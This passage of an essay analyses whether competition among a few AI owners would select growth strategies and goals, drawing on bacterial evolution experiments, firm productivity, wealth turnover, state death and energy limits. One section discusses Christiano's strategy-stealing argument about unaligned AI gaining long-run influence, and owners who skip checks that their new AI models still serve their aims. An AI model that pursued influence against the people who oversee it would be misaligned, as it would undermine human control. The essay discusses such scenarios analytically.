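Whether competitors converge also depends on what counts as the same strategy. Woodpeckers and aye-ayes, a kind of lemur, both dig grubs out of dead wood. The woodpecker uses a hammering beak and a long tongue, while the aye-aye uses chisel-like teeth and a long finger. They have converged on a food source but not on the anatomy for reaching it. Two AI owners could likewise grow equally fast, one by selling to the public and the other by supplying an army.

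### Twelve populations of bacteria

Gould thought nobody could perform his experiment, but Richard Lenski began a small version of it in 1988 with twelve identical populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Every day, researchers move 1 per cent of each population to a fresh flask with a little glucose, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later.

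The twelve populations evolved alike in many ways. All of them grew faster and had larger cells, and beneficial mutations often occurred in the same genes. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) covers nine of the populations after 40,000 to 60,000 generations. By then the bacteria's average fitness, measured by growth rate in direct competition, was roughly 70 per cent above their ancestor's, and two typical populations differed by only several per cent.

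Even a small difference in fitness matters if competition lasts long enough. If the researchers mixed two populations in equal numbers and one had 5 per cent higher fitness, the fitter one would make up 55 per cent of the mixture after six generations and 99 per cent after about 130. In the invented case of the five owners, total resources doubled about six times in fifty years, so owners whose growth rates had converged to within 5 per cent of each other would see little change in their shares in that time.

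One population had the lowest fitness at 40,000 generations, and so apparently the most room to improve, but over the next 20,000 it gained only half as much as the average. Lenski and colleagues suggest that its early mutations may have left it with fewer ways to improve.

The populations differ most in whether they can feed on citrate, a second possible food. The flasks contain about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose, because the experiment uses a 1950 recipe that included citrate for another purpose. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present. One population evolved this ability after about 31,000 generations, and its numbers later rose several-fold. None of the other eleven had evolved it after 65,000 generations.

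To find out why, Blount and his colleagues revived bacteria from 16 points in that population's history and let them evolve again, thousands of times in all. Only bacteria from generation 20,000 or later evolved the ability again, which suggests that it depended on earlier mutations.

Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, inserted the key mutation for using citrate into the original ancestor and 23 later strains. It seemed to raise the ancestor's fitness by about 1 per cent, though the evidence for any benefit was weak. It was harmful in 11 of the later strains, and lowered fitness by more than 20 per cent in five of those. They conclude that the first citrate users would have lost to rivals with better mutations for using glucose. Some of the mutations that accumulated afterwards made citrate use harmful. Citrate use could succeed only after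 further mutations had removed the harm and competition over glucose had eased. Fierce competition can therefore delay a discovery that would benefit whoever made it. An AI company that must beat its rivals every month might likewise neglect research that would take ten years to pay off.

Conway Morris accepts that this was a case of contingency but calls it "of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can use citrate, and wild *E. coli* sometimes acquire the ability from plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. He has a point about bacteria as a whole, but an ability that is almost certain to evolve somewhere among countless populations may be unlikely to evolve in any of a few isolated ones. If each population had a one-in-twelve chance of evolving citrate use, the chance of at least one in five populations evolving it would be about 35 per cent.

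Another replay showed that, in one of the twelve populations, a lineage that started with lower fitness eventually overtook its rivals because it was more likely to produce very useful mutations. A company with a slower-growing business but better research could overtake a rival in the same way.

A change of environment can erase some of these differences. When researchers fed another sugar, maltose, to bacteria from each of the twelve populations, the bacteria's fitness varied widely at first but became much more similar within 1,000 generations. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 evolution experiments and concluded that similar populations usually evolve in similar ways, and that history matters more the longer populations have been apart. By analogy, two AI companies that hire the same kinds of researchers should converge more readily than a company and an army.

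### Landscapes with one peak or many

The fitness landscape, which Sewall Wright introduced in 1932, is a way to picture whether populations converge on the same traits. Each point is a combination of traits, and its height is the fitness of that combination. Selection pushes a population uphill. If there is a single peak, populations tend to reach it wherever they start. If there are several, a population can get stuck on a low one, because every small change would lower its fitness.

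Firms can get stuck in the same way. In the invented example below, an owner's yearly growth depends on where it gets its chips and what software it runs on them.

| | Standard software | Custom software |
|---|---|---|
| Bought chips | 10% | 6% |
| Own chips | 7% | 12% |

An owner with bought chips and standard software grows at 10 per cent. Changing only its chips or only its software lowers its growth, so it will never reach 12 per cent by making one change at a time and keeping only improvements.

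The management scholar Daniel Levinthal applied this idea to firms in 1997, using a model by the biologist Stuart Kauffman. Each simulated firm has N features, and each feature's contribution depends on K of the others. When K is zero, the landscape has one peak, and firms that keep making small improvements all end up identical. When K is higher, the landscape has more peaks, and firms that started in different places can stay different for good. If N is 10 and every feature depends on all the others, about 93 of the 1,024 possible combinations are peaks, on average.

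A good AI adviser could identify the higher peak and recommend both changes at once, but making the changes might take years. Suppose the owner in the example had to grow at 7 per cent for three years while it developed its own chips. It would then need four to five years at 12 per cent to make up the lost growth. A patient owner would probably accept that, but one that expected a takeover next year might not. Better advice should therefore make owners' strategies more alike, but not identical.

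### Lasting differences between firms

Competition among ordinary firms has not made them equally productive. Chad Syverson found that, within a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a factory at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found that the same ratio was more than five to one in China and India.

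Some of these differences come from management. In a 2007 study, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen scored 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany on 18 practices, such as how they tracked production and rewarded good work. Higher-scoring firms tended to be more productive and profitable. Poor management was more common where competition was weak and in family firms that had passed to the eldest son.

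That study could not show whether better management made firms successful or success allowed them to afford better managers. In a later experiment, Bloom and other colleagues gave some Indian textile companies' factories free advice from consultants. Productivity in those factories rose by about 17 per cent in the first year. Many owners had not known about the practices or had not believed they would help.

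An AI adviser could correct that kind of ignorance cheaply, so differences in management should shrink. But Syverson's studies of ready-mixed concrete suggest that only direct competition removes weak producers. Concrete is expensive to transport, so firms compete mainly with their neighbours, and productivity varies less between firms in areas with many producers. An AI owner with a protected home market could stay inefficient for a long time.

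### Copying a strategy without its goals

Owners can adopt the same growth strategy for different purposes. In the invented case, the foundation's share fell to 4 per cent because it spent half its income on hospitals. If it had reinvested everything, as the magnate did, each would have held about 30 per cent after fifty years. The foundation could then have built far more hospitals, if it still wanted to.

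Christiano calls a general version of this idea the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from an argument about games such as noughts and crosses. The second player cannot have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy.

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applies the idea to AI systems that do not share human goals. The assumption is that a group of people can gain about as much influence over the long-run future as such a system with similar resources, by using a strategy comparable to whatever one it uses. Their gains must be in a flexible form, such as money or computing power, that they can later use for their own ends. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the rest. If the people form 99 equal groups, each as good at gaining influence as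 the AI, by symmetry each group and the AI should expect to end up with 1 per cent of the total influence.

Christiano lists many ways in which the assumption could fail. Several of them also apply to competition among owners with obedient AI:

- Some goals cannot wait. A patient who needs treatment today will not benefit from a hospital built in fifty years.
- People are fragile. If industry made the planet dangerous, a magnate might need to protect only one person, while a democracy would have to protect millions.
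- Caring about something gives rivals a way to make threats. A rival could extort money from the foundation by threatening its patients.
- Reckless owners may accept risks that others refuse. An owner that does not mind a small chance of human extinction has more options than one that does.

An owner that cares about the present doesn't have to grow more slowly forever. Suppose the foundation spent half its endowment on hospitals at once and then, like the other four owners, reinvested everything. Its share would drop from 20 to 11 per cent and then stay there. If it instead spent half its income every year, its share would keep falling. Christiano makes a similar distinction when he writes that unaligned AI may gain a one-time advantage from caring more about the long term.

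In a reply to Christiano, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, argues that even a one-time loss could sacrifice much of the future's potential value. Dai also argues that an AI system that defers to its owner's mistakes will do worse than one that ignores them, and that owners may reject strategies too complex for them to understand. Christiano answers that an owner need not approve every step. It could ask its AI for "flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" and leave the methods to the system. That would let a careless owner compete with a clever one, provided the careless owner knew to ask for this and did not keep interfering.

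### Whether competition keeps shaping values

If strategy-stealing worked perfectly, competition would favour patient and skilled owners, whatever they planned to do with their winnings. But owners must also make sure their future leaders and machines still share their goals. If that takes time or money, owners who care less about preserving their goals will grow faster.

Suppose two owners can each grow their capacity by 50 per cent a year. One pauses all expansion for a month each year to check that its new AI models still serve its aims. The other skips the check and is about twice as large after twenty years. It may also have drifted from its original aims, so the goal that prevails could be one that neither owner started with.

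Reliable intent alignment would weaken this pressure, because an owner could trust its new systems without long checks. Some pressure would remain, because a state still has to choose its next government and a magnate may have to choose an heir. Owners that accept almost any capable successor have an advantage over those that insist on a loyal one, unless that successor breaks away and takes resources with it.

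Small acts of generosity should survive competition more easily. An owner that earns 10 per cent a year and gives away a millionth of its income would take more than seven million years to fall to half the size of an otherwise identical owner that gives nothing. Competition would put much more pressure on kindness that meant giving up a large source of income, such as factories that poisoned the air.

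### Values that competition might produce

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a December 2025 talk, published on his blog in January 2026, that competition might produce values that people would recognise. He was answering the fear that intense competition among many AI systems would leave only identical machines that care about nothing except power.

Millidge points out that plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced all the others. One reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type does worse as it becomes more common. As a species spreads, others evolve ways to exploit or resist it. A similar effect could stop owners from converging completely on one strategy. If four of the five owners sold the same AI service, the fifth might do better by selling a different one.

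On this account, many human values exist because groups that cooperate beat groups that don't. Affection helps allies stay together, and anger makes people punish cheats. Millidge expects such values to develop only under certain conditions, including roughly equal power, gains from trade, and repeated encounters between competitors who remember how others behaved. Competitors must also be unable to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them, so that they rely on general rules such as "don't steal".

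A handful of AI owners would meet some of these conditions. They would deal with one another for decades, and several could unite against one that became too strong. Suppose two owners each gain 3 from every round of cooperation. If one cheats, it gains 5 in that round, and both gain 1 in each later round. Cheating yields more in total only if the chance of another round is below one half, so long-lived owners have good reason to cooperate until they expect their dealings to end.

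Obedient AI would undermine two of the other conditions. A good AI adviser could work out when cheating was safe, so its owner would have less need for general rules. Power might also become less equal. Millidge argues that the difficulty of controlling distant generals and officials has limited the size of empires. An owner whose machines never rebelled would avoid much of that difficulty.

Critics of the talk also doubt that this kind of cooperation is what people value. An ally that helps only while it benefits from helping will stop when the situation changes, whereas a friend might continue. Evolution could also have stabilised cooperation with instincts very different from human ones. And the powerful can cooperate without including anyone else, just as people have cooperated with one another for thousands of years while treating many other animals badly. Millidge's argument makes it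 more plausible that a few owners would keep their promises to one another, but it offers little reassurance to people without any AI capacity.

### Goals that spread with a winning strategy

A goal can also spread without helping its owner. In 1974, John Maynard Smith and John Haigh described how this happens to genes. When a useful mutation spreads, neutral variants near it on the same chromosome spread too, which biologists call genetic hitchhiking. In sexual species, the shuffling of genes between generations gradually separates the neutral variants from the useful mutation. A bacterium passes on all its genes together when it divides, so every neutral mutation in a cell that outcompetes others spreads too.

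Companies and states also tend to grow as wholes, so traits that don't help them grow can spread along with those that do. The magnate's wish to settle planets contributes to growth because it is the reason the magnate reinvests so much. But the magnate may also have a religion, a taste in architecture and a view on how to treat animals. If the magnate came to own nearly everything, those preferences would govern nearly everything, although none of them had made the magnate's capacity grow. English similarly reached Australia because British settlers brought it, not because its grammar gave it an advantage.

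Owners who foresee competition can copy a rival's strategy without being replaced, and so keep their own goals. Such copying does for strategies and goals what the shuffling of genes does for neighbouring variants. Suppose a strategy grows faster than its rivals by s a year and starts with a share x of all capacity. It begins with one goal attached, which no other owner shares. Each year, a small fraction r of all capacity switches to a goal picked at random from the whole population. If r is much smaller than s, the share of capacity that ends up with some other goal is roughly

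(r/s) × ln(1/x)

If the growth gap is 5 percentage points and 0.1 per cent of capacity switches goals each year, this comes to about 3 per cent when the strategy starts with one owner in five, and about 14 per cent when it starts with one in a thousand. A strategy with a larger starting share takes over sooner, which leaves less time for mixing. A winner's unrelated goals are therefore most likely to spread with its strategy when there are few owners and they rarely copy one another.

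## War, revolution and expropriation as causes of turnover

Competition can sort owners by strategy only while they keep what they gain. Armies, revolutionaries and governments have often taken everything from people who were steadily growing richer, and an owner of data centres could lose them the same way. But many great fortunes have declined in peacetime, as heirs spent and divided them and newcomers' fortunes grew faster.

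### What the world wars did to the rich

In *The Great Leveler*, the historian Walter Scheidel argues that only violent events have reduced inequality significantly since people began to farm. He lists four kinds: wars that mobilise whole populations, revolutions that transform societies, collapses of states, and catastrophic plagues.

In a column for VoxEU, Scheidel compares the fall in the top 1 per cent's share of income during the Second World War with its longer decline. In France, 92 per cent of the decline between 1938 and the early 1980s had taken place by 1945. The war years account for three-quarters of the corresponding decline in Canada and more than half of it in the United States.

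RANE's *The Price We Pay for Better Living* (2017) gives several reasons why the world wars reduced income inequality. Governments taxed the rich to pay for armies of millions. Top income tax rates typically rose from about 5 per cent to 50 per cent between 1914 and 1918, fell below 30 per cent in the 1920s and rose to 65 per cent or more in the 1940s. Labour shortages raised the wages of unskilled workers, and the fighting destroyed a great deal of capital. In industrial countries, the average Gini coefficient for income, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, fell from above 0.5 before 1914 to below 0.3 after 1945.

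Thomas Piketty describes a similar collapse in wealth in France, where he estimates that the richest 1 per cent owned about 60 per cent of the country's wealth in the 1910s and 20 to 30 per cent in the 1950s and 1960s. He attributes the fall to bombing, inflation, nationalisation and lost foreign investments, and thinks that high taxes then kept the old fortunes from growing back. Arnott, Bernstein and Wu (2015), in *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth*, reject most of Piketty's conclusions but accept that capital shrank. They estimate that the world's capital was worth roughly six years of income in the late nineteenth century, fell to about two after the wars and the Depression, and is back to about six today.

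The income share of the rich also fell in Ireland, Portugal, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland, which stayed out of the Second World War. Perhaps the nearby war forced these countries to raise taxes too. But the fall could also have had peaceful causes, such as the growing power of voters who were not rich.

Levelling is also different from turnover. If a war halves every large fortune, the gap between the rich and everyone else narrows, but the rich keep the same ranking among themselves. Ten new families could also replace a country's ten richest without any change in inequality. Figures for the top 1 per cent cannot distinguish levelling from turnover, and turnover matters more in a contest among a few owners of AI.

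### What revolutions failed to confiscate

Revolutions have removed owners more thoroughly. The Bolsheviks abolished private landownership the day after they seized power in 1917, and within a year they had taken over the banks and large industry. Filip Novokmet, Piketty and Gabriel Zucman estimate that the top 1 per cent's share of Russian income fell from just under 20 per cent in 1905 to 4 or 5 per cent in Soviet times. It rose above 20 per cent after communism collapsed, but the new rich were mostly former officials, managers and traders, not the heirs of tsarist landowners.

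In China after 1949, the Communists redistributed more than 40 per cent of the farmland and killed very large numbers of landlords. During the Cultural Revolution they also closed schools and universities to stop educated families from passing on their advantages. The two upheavals made people much more equal for a time, but Alesina, Seror and colleagues (2020) found in *Persistence Despite Revolutions* that almost half a century later, people whose grandparents had belonged to the old elite earned 16 per cent more than others and had over 11 per cent more years of schooling. They also found that these families had passed on knowledge, skills and values, and that their networks of relatives had survived.

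These grandchildren recovered an income advantage of 16 per cent over other people, but not their grandparents' estates. An advantage of that size doesn't give anyone control of a village, let alone a country, so the revolution succeeded in removing particular owners from power.

The American Civil War freed about four million people whom the law had treated as property. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) compares White Southern households that had been equally wealthy in 1860 but had owned different numbers of slaves. Those with more slaves had lost substantially more wealth by 1870. Their sons had almost caught up by 1900, and their grandsons had caught up by 1940. Marriages and other ties to elite families may have helped, while inherited skill seems to have mattered less. The comparison is with other Southerners, so it doesn't show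 that slaveholding families regained their place in the country as a whole.

In both countries, families kept things that were hard to seize. An AI owner might keep less, because if it relied on its AI systems for most of its skill, it could lose that skill along with its data centres. But an owner can copy a trained model, unlike a farm, and a hidden copy abroad would let it start again once it found some chips. It would also need allies among the remaining owners, and it would have none if a single rival held almost everything.

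### How fortunes fade in peacetime

*Forbes* magazine has listed the 400 richest Americans every year since 1982. According to Arnott and colleagues, 34 of the people on the first list were still there in 2014. Many of the others had died, so the researchers also traced families. They found that descendants or survivors of 69 of the original families were on the 2014 list and held 39 per cent of its total wealth. On average, the families on a given year's list owned less than half of the listed wealth 23 years later.

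No revolution or invasion caused this. Arnott and colleagues name ten causes, including taxes, charity, bad investments, legal fees, spending and the division of estates among children. If a fortune earns 5 per cent a year and each cause reduces that return by one percentage point, the fortune shrinks by 5 per cent a year and halves in 14 years. This calculation is only an illustration, and it probably counts some losses twice, since one of the ten causes is that investments earn less than 5 per cent.

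The Rockefellers are their best example. In 1918, John D. Rockefeller was worth nearly two million times the average American's yearly income. His grandson David, the only Rockefeller on the 2014 list, was worth 51,000 times the average income. By then there were hundreds of Rockefellers, so much of the decline came from dividing the fortune. Part of it may also come from starting with the richest man in the world. Anyone at the very top in a given year has probably had unusually good luck, and will tend to slip back even if he manages his money well.

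Most families on the first *Forbes* list did not become poor. Arnott and colleagues estimate that the original fortunes, including those that dropped off the list, grew about sixfold on average by 2014. But the fortune needed to make the list rose eightfold after inflation. Many of these families grew richer but fell behind others, like the foundation in the invented case of the five owners.

Families that leave such lists are hard to follow, so Arnott and colleagues had to guess how their fortunes changed in the year they dropped out. Zheng (2021) avoided survivorship bias by building records that follow families whether or not they stay rich. Researchers also disagree about how much birth still matters. *The enduring importance of family wealth* (Korom, Lutter and Beckert, 2017) uses the same *Forbes* lists to argue that it matters a good deal.

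Newcomers have changed the list at least as much as decay has. Steven Kaplan and Joshua Rauh found that 69 per cent of the people on the 2011 list had started their own businesses, up from 40 per cent in 1982, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Joshua Rauh*.

When newcomers enter the ranks of the richest, the total wealth of that group can rise even if its original members have not become richer. Suppose the ten richest people in a country own $10 billion each, and an eleventh owns $9 billion. One of the ten then loses $4 billion, the eleventh gains $5 billion, and nobody else's wealth changes. The original ten are now $4 billion poorer in total, but the top ten own $104 billion, up from $100 billion, because someone with $14 billion has replaced someone with $6 billion.

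*Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares* (Gomez, 2023) divides that growth into three terms. The "within" term measures growth in the wealth of those who started at the top, the "between" term measures changes of rank, and the third term covers deaths and population growth. For the *Forbes* 400, the between term accounts for half of the recent rise in the share of wealth at the top.

Turnover has slowed, however. In *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, Fernholz and Hagler (2024) compared families' ranks with their ranks five years later. The correlation, which would be 1 if nobody changed places, rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to more than 0.7 after 2010. The top 50 families' share of the listed wealth rose from about 35 per cent in 1985 to almost 55 per cent in 2020. Larger random swings in wealth would have increased both inequality and turnover, so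 Fernholz and Hagler suggest that the richest families may instead have been earning higher returns. They acknowledge that the list may have become more accurate, which would make it look more stable.

Several of these peaceful causes don't apply to companies and states, which don't die of old age, split their wealth among children or pay inheritance tax. Future technology might spare magnates some of this too. A handful of AI owners would then face mostly newcomers and excessive spending as peaceful threats, so violence and politics would account for a larger share of turnover than they have among rich Americans.

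### The death of states

The *Forbes* lists also come from a country that nobody has conquered in modern times, while many other states have been conquered. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), she reports that a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when there were about a third as many states as there are now. About a quarter of all states died violently.

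That is very roughly 0.5 per cent a year for each state. If five states each faced this risk independently, the chance that at least one would die within fifty years would be about 70 per cent. Real conquests came in clusters, especially around the two world wars, so long safe periods alternated with much more dangerous ones.

Fazal's statistical study, *State Death in the International System* (2004), found that power gave states little protection and that location mattered more. States that lay between two rivals were significantly more likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would take them first. Austria, Prussia and Russia had divided Poland among themselves in this way by 1795. Poland returned in 1918, and about half of the states that have died violently since 1816 also came back. Nationalist resistance made a return more likely.

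Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. Fazal attributes much of this to a norm against conquest, which the United States helped to enforce, though she also mentions nuclear weapons and trade. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, she warned in *Conquests Are Back* (2025) that the norm was crumbling.

The Bolshevik revolution wiped out shareholders in Russian companies, and the Shanghai stock exchange closed in 1949 and did not reopen until 1990. Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, assembled share prices for 39 countries to find out how much the usual figures for American returns depend on the American market having survived. From 1921 to 1996, American shares rose by 4.3 per cent a year after inflation, the most of any country. The median for the other countries was 0.8 per cent. Investors who followed the same strategy of holding shares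 therefore got very different results depending on the country. Over 75 years, the first rate multiplies an investment about 24-fold and the second less than twofold.

### When a shock counts as selection

A shock, however violent, counts as selection only if owners' strategies affected their chances of surviving it. The same test applies to the earthquake that halved the magnate's capacity.

Suppose each of five equal owners has its own strategy, and a war eliminates three of them. If all five are equally vulnerable, each has a 40 per cent chance of surviving, and each survivor ends up with half of all capacity. An owner's expected share is therefore 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 per cent, the same as before the war. The war changes who holds the capacity but favours no strategy, so it is pure drift. Now suppose one owner has spread its data centres across several continents, which raises its chance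 of survival to 60 per cent. Its expected share rises to 30 per cent. The extra ten points are due to selection, but whether the owner ends up with half of all capacity or none still depends on chance.

By this test, emancipation selected against holding wealth in slaves, because among equally rich families, those who had owned more slaves lost more. The Russian Revolution ruined good and bad investors alike, so among large owners it was mostly drift, except that it favoured those who had moved their money abroad. A state cannot choose its neighbours, so the deaths of states that lay between two rivals were also mostly drift.

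Diplomacy is harder to classify. Fazal notes that in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, African and Asian states that had only trade agreements with colonial powers were more likely to die than Latin American and Middle Eastern states that hosted their embassies. Good diplomacy may have saved some states. But the colonial powers decided where to open embassies and may have avoided places they hoped to conquer.

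The test would be very hard to apply to a single war among five owners. Suppose two survive, and someone looks for traits that both survivors have and the other three lack. Any trait that exactly two of the five owners share has a one-in-ten chance of fitting this pattern by luck, so checking twenty such traits would produce about two false explanations on average.

### Bottlenecks and an AI bust

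Biologists call a sharp, temporary fall in numbers a population bottleneck. By the 1890s hunters had killed all but a few dozen northern elephant seals. There are now well over 100,000, but they are unusually alike genetically, because most of the old variants died with the seals that carried them and new ones accumulate more slowly than numbers can recover.

Suppose four of twenty owners share a goal. If ten owners survive a crisis at random, the goal has a 4 per cent chance of disappearing. If only three survive, the chance is 49 per cent. A lost goal returns only if someone adopts it again, even if the three survivors later own far more AI capacity than the original twenty did.

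A collapse in AI investment could cause such a bottleneck without any violence. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a bust like the one that hit the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the American financial panic of 1893, companies that owned about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt. Bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised and merged many of them, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the track.

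Unlike an earthquake, a bust leaves the machines intact, so when an AI company goes bankrupt, a richer company can buy its chips cheaply. Baker (2026) points out in *After the AI Bubble Crashes* that an index of AI and technology shares in China has already fallen by 40 per cent, even as Chinese AI has gained a larger share of the world market. A crash in share prices can therefore change who owns AI capacity without reducing the capacity itself. Economists and business leaders still disagree about how much damage an American bust would do, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026).

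The survivors would probably not be a random sample. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that the largest technology companies have enough money to withstand short-term losses. Google can pay for chips from its advertising income, while OpenAI still needs investors. If a bust led Google to absorb Anthropic and nothing else changed in the end-2025 estimates of computing use, the effective number of labs would fall from 4.5 to 3.1.

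Such a bust would select against owners that grow on borrowed or investors' money. It would also favour some companies for reasons unrelated to how they run AI. Google's financial cushion comes from a search engine it built long before the present boom. If Anthropic had the better AI strategy and the more popular models but ran short of cash for six months, the bust could eliminate that strategy.

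New entrants could restore some of the lost variety. After earlier booms, they used infrastructure that failed companies had left behind. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* doubts that the benefits would spread as widely this time, but suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, might serve a similar purpose after a bust if regulation supports them. Their users would still need chips, though, and the survivors would own most of those.

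### Governments as a threat and a protector

Governments have recently intervened in the ownership of AI capacity. In August 2025 the American government agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for grants it had already promised. A 2024 American law required the Chinese company ByteDance, a large developer of AI, to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the market. In January 2026 ByteDance transferred the business to a new company in which it kept a stake of less than a fifth. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. It suspended the order within weeks, after China had blocked exports of the company's chips.

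All three cases show that an owner's hold on its assets depends on the state where those assets are located, although none of these governments confiscated an AI company as the Bolsheviks did banks. ByteDance and Nexperia were vulnerable because of their owners' nationality, not how they ran their businesses, so this kind of intervention is mostly drift with respect to growth strategies. It becomes selection if owners can protect themselves by moving to a friendlier country or by making themselves useful to its government. Competition would then favour owners whose goals the government can tolerate.

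Competition authorities could also make owners more independent of one another. In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, published a report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* uses the report to argue that developers who accept investment and computing power from a cloud company become tied to a firm they might otherwise have displaced. It calls for regulators to make the companies undo these shareholdings, and mentions reports that the commission is examining Microsoft's AI and cloud business. Separate ownership would make it harder for a few companies to absorb the rest, but developers that lost a wealthy backer might be more likely to fail in a bust.

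Governments may instead rescue AI companies. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Scherer considers arguments for a rescue, including some that people have already made, and rejects them all. He objects that the public would pay for the companies' gamble.

A rescue would also change which strategies prosper. The reckless owner in an earlier example, which risked losing nine-tenths of its holdings in a rare disaster, eventually fell behind a careful owner that grew by 10 per cent a year. If the government limited the reckless owner's loss in each disaster to half, its holdings would compound at 10.2 per cent a year and slowly overtake the careful owner's.

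## How many rounds of selection fit before growth ends

At ordinary growth rates, a slightly better growth strategy can take centuries to outweigh luck, and few owners in history have kept their holdings that long. If AI makes growth much faster, owners' holdings could grow as much in a few decades as they otherwise would in a thousand years. How far selection gets would then depend on how many times those holdings can double before growth ends.

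### Why doublings are a better clock than years

According to Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, yearly growth in world output first passed 0.03 per cent around 5000 BC, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. At those rates, output goes through about a fiftieth of a doubling, a fifth of a doubling and two doublings, respectively, in fifty years. Selection among owners would therefore have had about a hundred times as much growth to act on in fifty years of the twentieth century as in fifty years around 5000 BC.

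Suppose one owner always grows a fraction d faster than another. If d is 0.1, it grows by 11 per cent when the other grows by 10, and by 55 per cent when the other grows by 50. While the slower owner's holdings double n times, the faster owner's double n(1 + d) times, so

change in the ratio of their holdings = 2^(nd)

The formula does not depend on how long the doublings take. With a d of 0.1, ten doublings make the faster owner twice as large relative to its rival as it was before, whether they take three centuries or ten months.

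The formula fits owners who each reinvest a fixed share of their income, such as the earlier pair that reinvest 95 and 80 per cent, the first of which grows 19 per cent faster. For owners who spend a fixed share of their wealth, selection still depends on how many years pass, so faster growth leaves it less time. If the growth rates of two such owners differ by 0.75 percentage points a year, 44 yearly doublings would change the ratio of their wealth only 1.4-fold.

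### How many doublings physics allows

Energy gives a rough upper limit on the number of doublings. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts the world's energy use at 633 exajoules a year, or about 2 × 10¹³ watts. About 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth, some 8,600 times as much, so energy use could double about 13 times before matching it. Matching the Sun's total output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts would take about 44 doublings. An error of a factor of two in today's energy use would change these counts by only one doubling.

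Thirteen doublings is optimistic for growth on Earth, because it requires perfect use of all the sunlight that falls on land and sea. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* calculates that solar panels on all the world's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, which is eight doublings away. Fusion of the deuterium in seawater could supply far more energy, but all of it would end up as heat. In Nachtrieb and Smith's model, about 14 doublings of energy from such sources would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. By a rough calculation from the same figures, ten doublings would warm it by about 10 degrees. Most of the 44 doublings would therefore have to happen in space.

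Beyond the Sun, the speed of light limits growth, because a civilisation must reach new stars at an increasing speed to keep growing exponentially. Nachtrieb and Smith's formula implies that, at 15 per cent growth a year, the frontier would reach the speed of light 20 light years from home, after about 51 doublings. The next ten doublings would take about 180 years instead of 46. If resources doubled every year, the frontier would reach that speed only about four light years out, roughly the distance to the nearest star. An economy growing that fast would therefore be close to the end of exponential growth after 44 doublings, while one growing by 1 per cent a year could have about 63.

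Owners of AI could also gain without the world using more energy. Chips that did a thousand times as much work per watt would add ten doublings of computing power. Data centres use about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, so their use could double six times if they took over the rest. In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, Abbot and Malani (2025) study the limit set by waste heat and find that innovation, and substitutes for scarce resources, might let economic growth continue for about a thousand years. At 2 per cent a year, that would be about 29 doublings.

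### Luck over 44 doublings

An invented example shows how often the faster owner would finish ahead. Two owners start with equal holdings, and each has an independent random shock during each doubling, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in logarithms. A shock of one standard deviation leaves an owner about 22 per cent larger than expected if it is favourable, or about 18 per cent smaller if it is unfavourable. After n doublings, the faster owner's expected lead in logarithms is nd × ln 2, with a standard deviation of 0.2 × √(2n).

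| Faster owner's advantage | Ratio after 13 doublings | Chance of being ahead | Ratio after 44 doublings | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 54% | 1.4 | 56% |
| 10% | 2.5 | 81% | 21 | 95% |
| 19% (reinvests 95% against 80%) | 5.4 | 95% | about 300 | 99.9% |

The ratios are for growth without shocks, and the table counts the slower owner's doublings. If the total doubles 44 times instead, the slower owner doubles fewer times, because the faster one comes to make up most of the total. The ratio of 21 then falls to 17, and the ratio of 300 falls to about 140.

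With these shocks, an owner with a 1 per cent advantage would need about 4,500 doublings to have a 95 per cent chance of being ahead. That many is physically impossible, because about 266 doublings would turn a single atom into as many atoms as the observable universe contains. Since growth must end, selection can act reliably only on differences above a minimum size, much as the drift barrier limits it in biology. Over 44 doublings, luck outweighs any advantage below about 6 per cent, and over 13 doublings that threshold rises to about 11 per cent.

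Luck matters more when several owners compete. If an owner with a 10 per cent advantage faced four identical rivals instead of one, its chance of finishing first after 44 doublings would fall to about 85 per cent. An owner with a 1 per cent advantage would have a 26 per cent chance, compared with 20 per cent for an owner with no advantage.

### Shocks that follow growth and shocks that follow the calendar

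The example assumed that each doubling involves the same amount of luck, however long it takes. That seems right for investment risk. Each time an owner doubles its capacity, it must choose chips, sites and products, and it may choose badly, so mistakes happen more often when doublings are faster.

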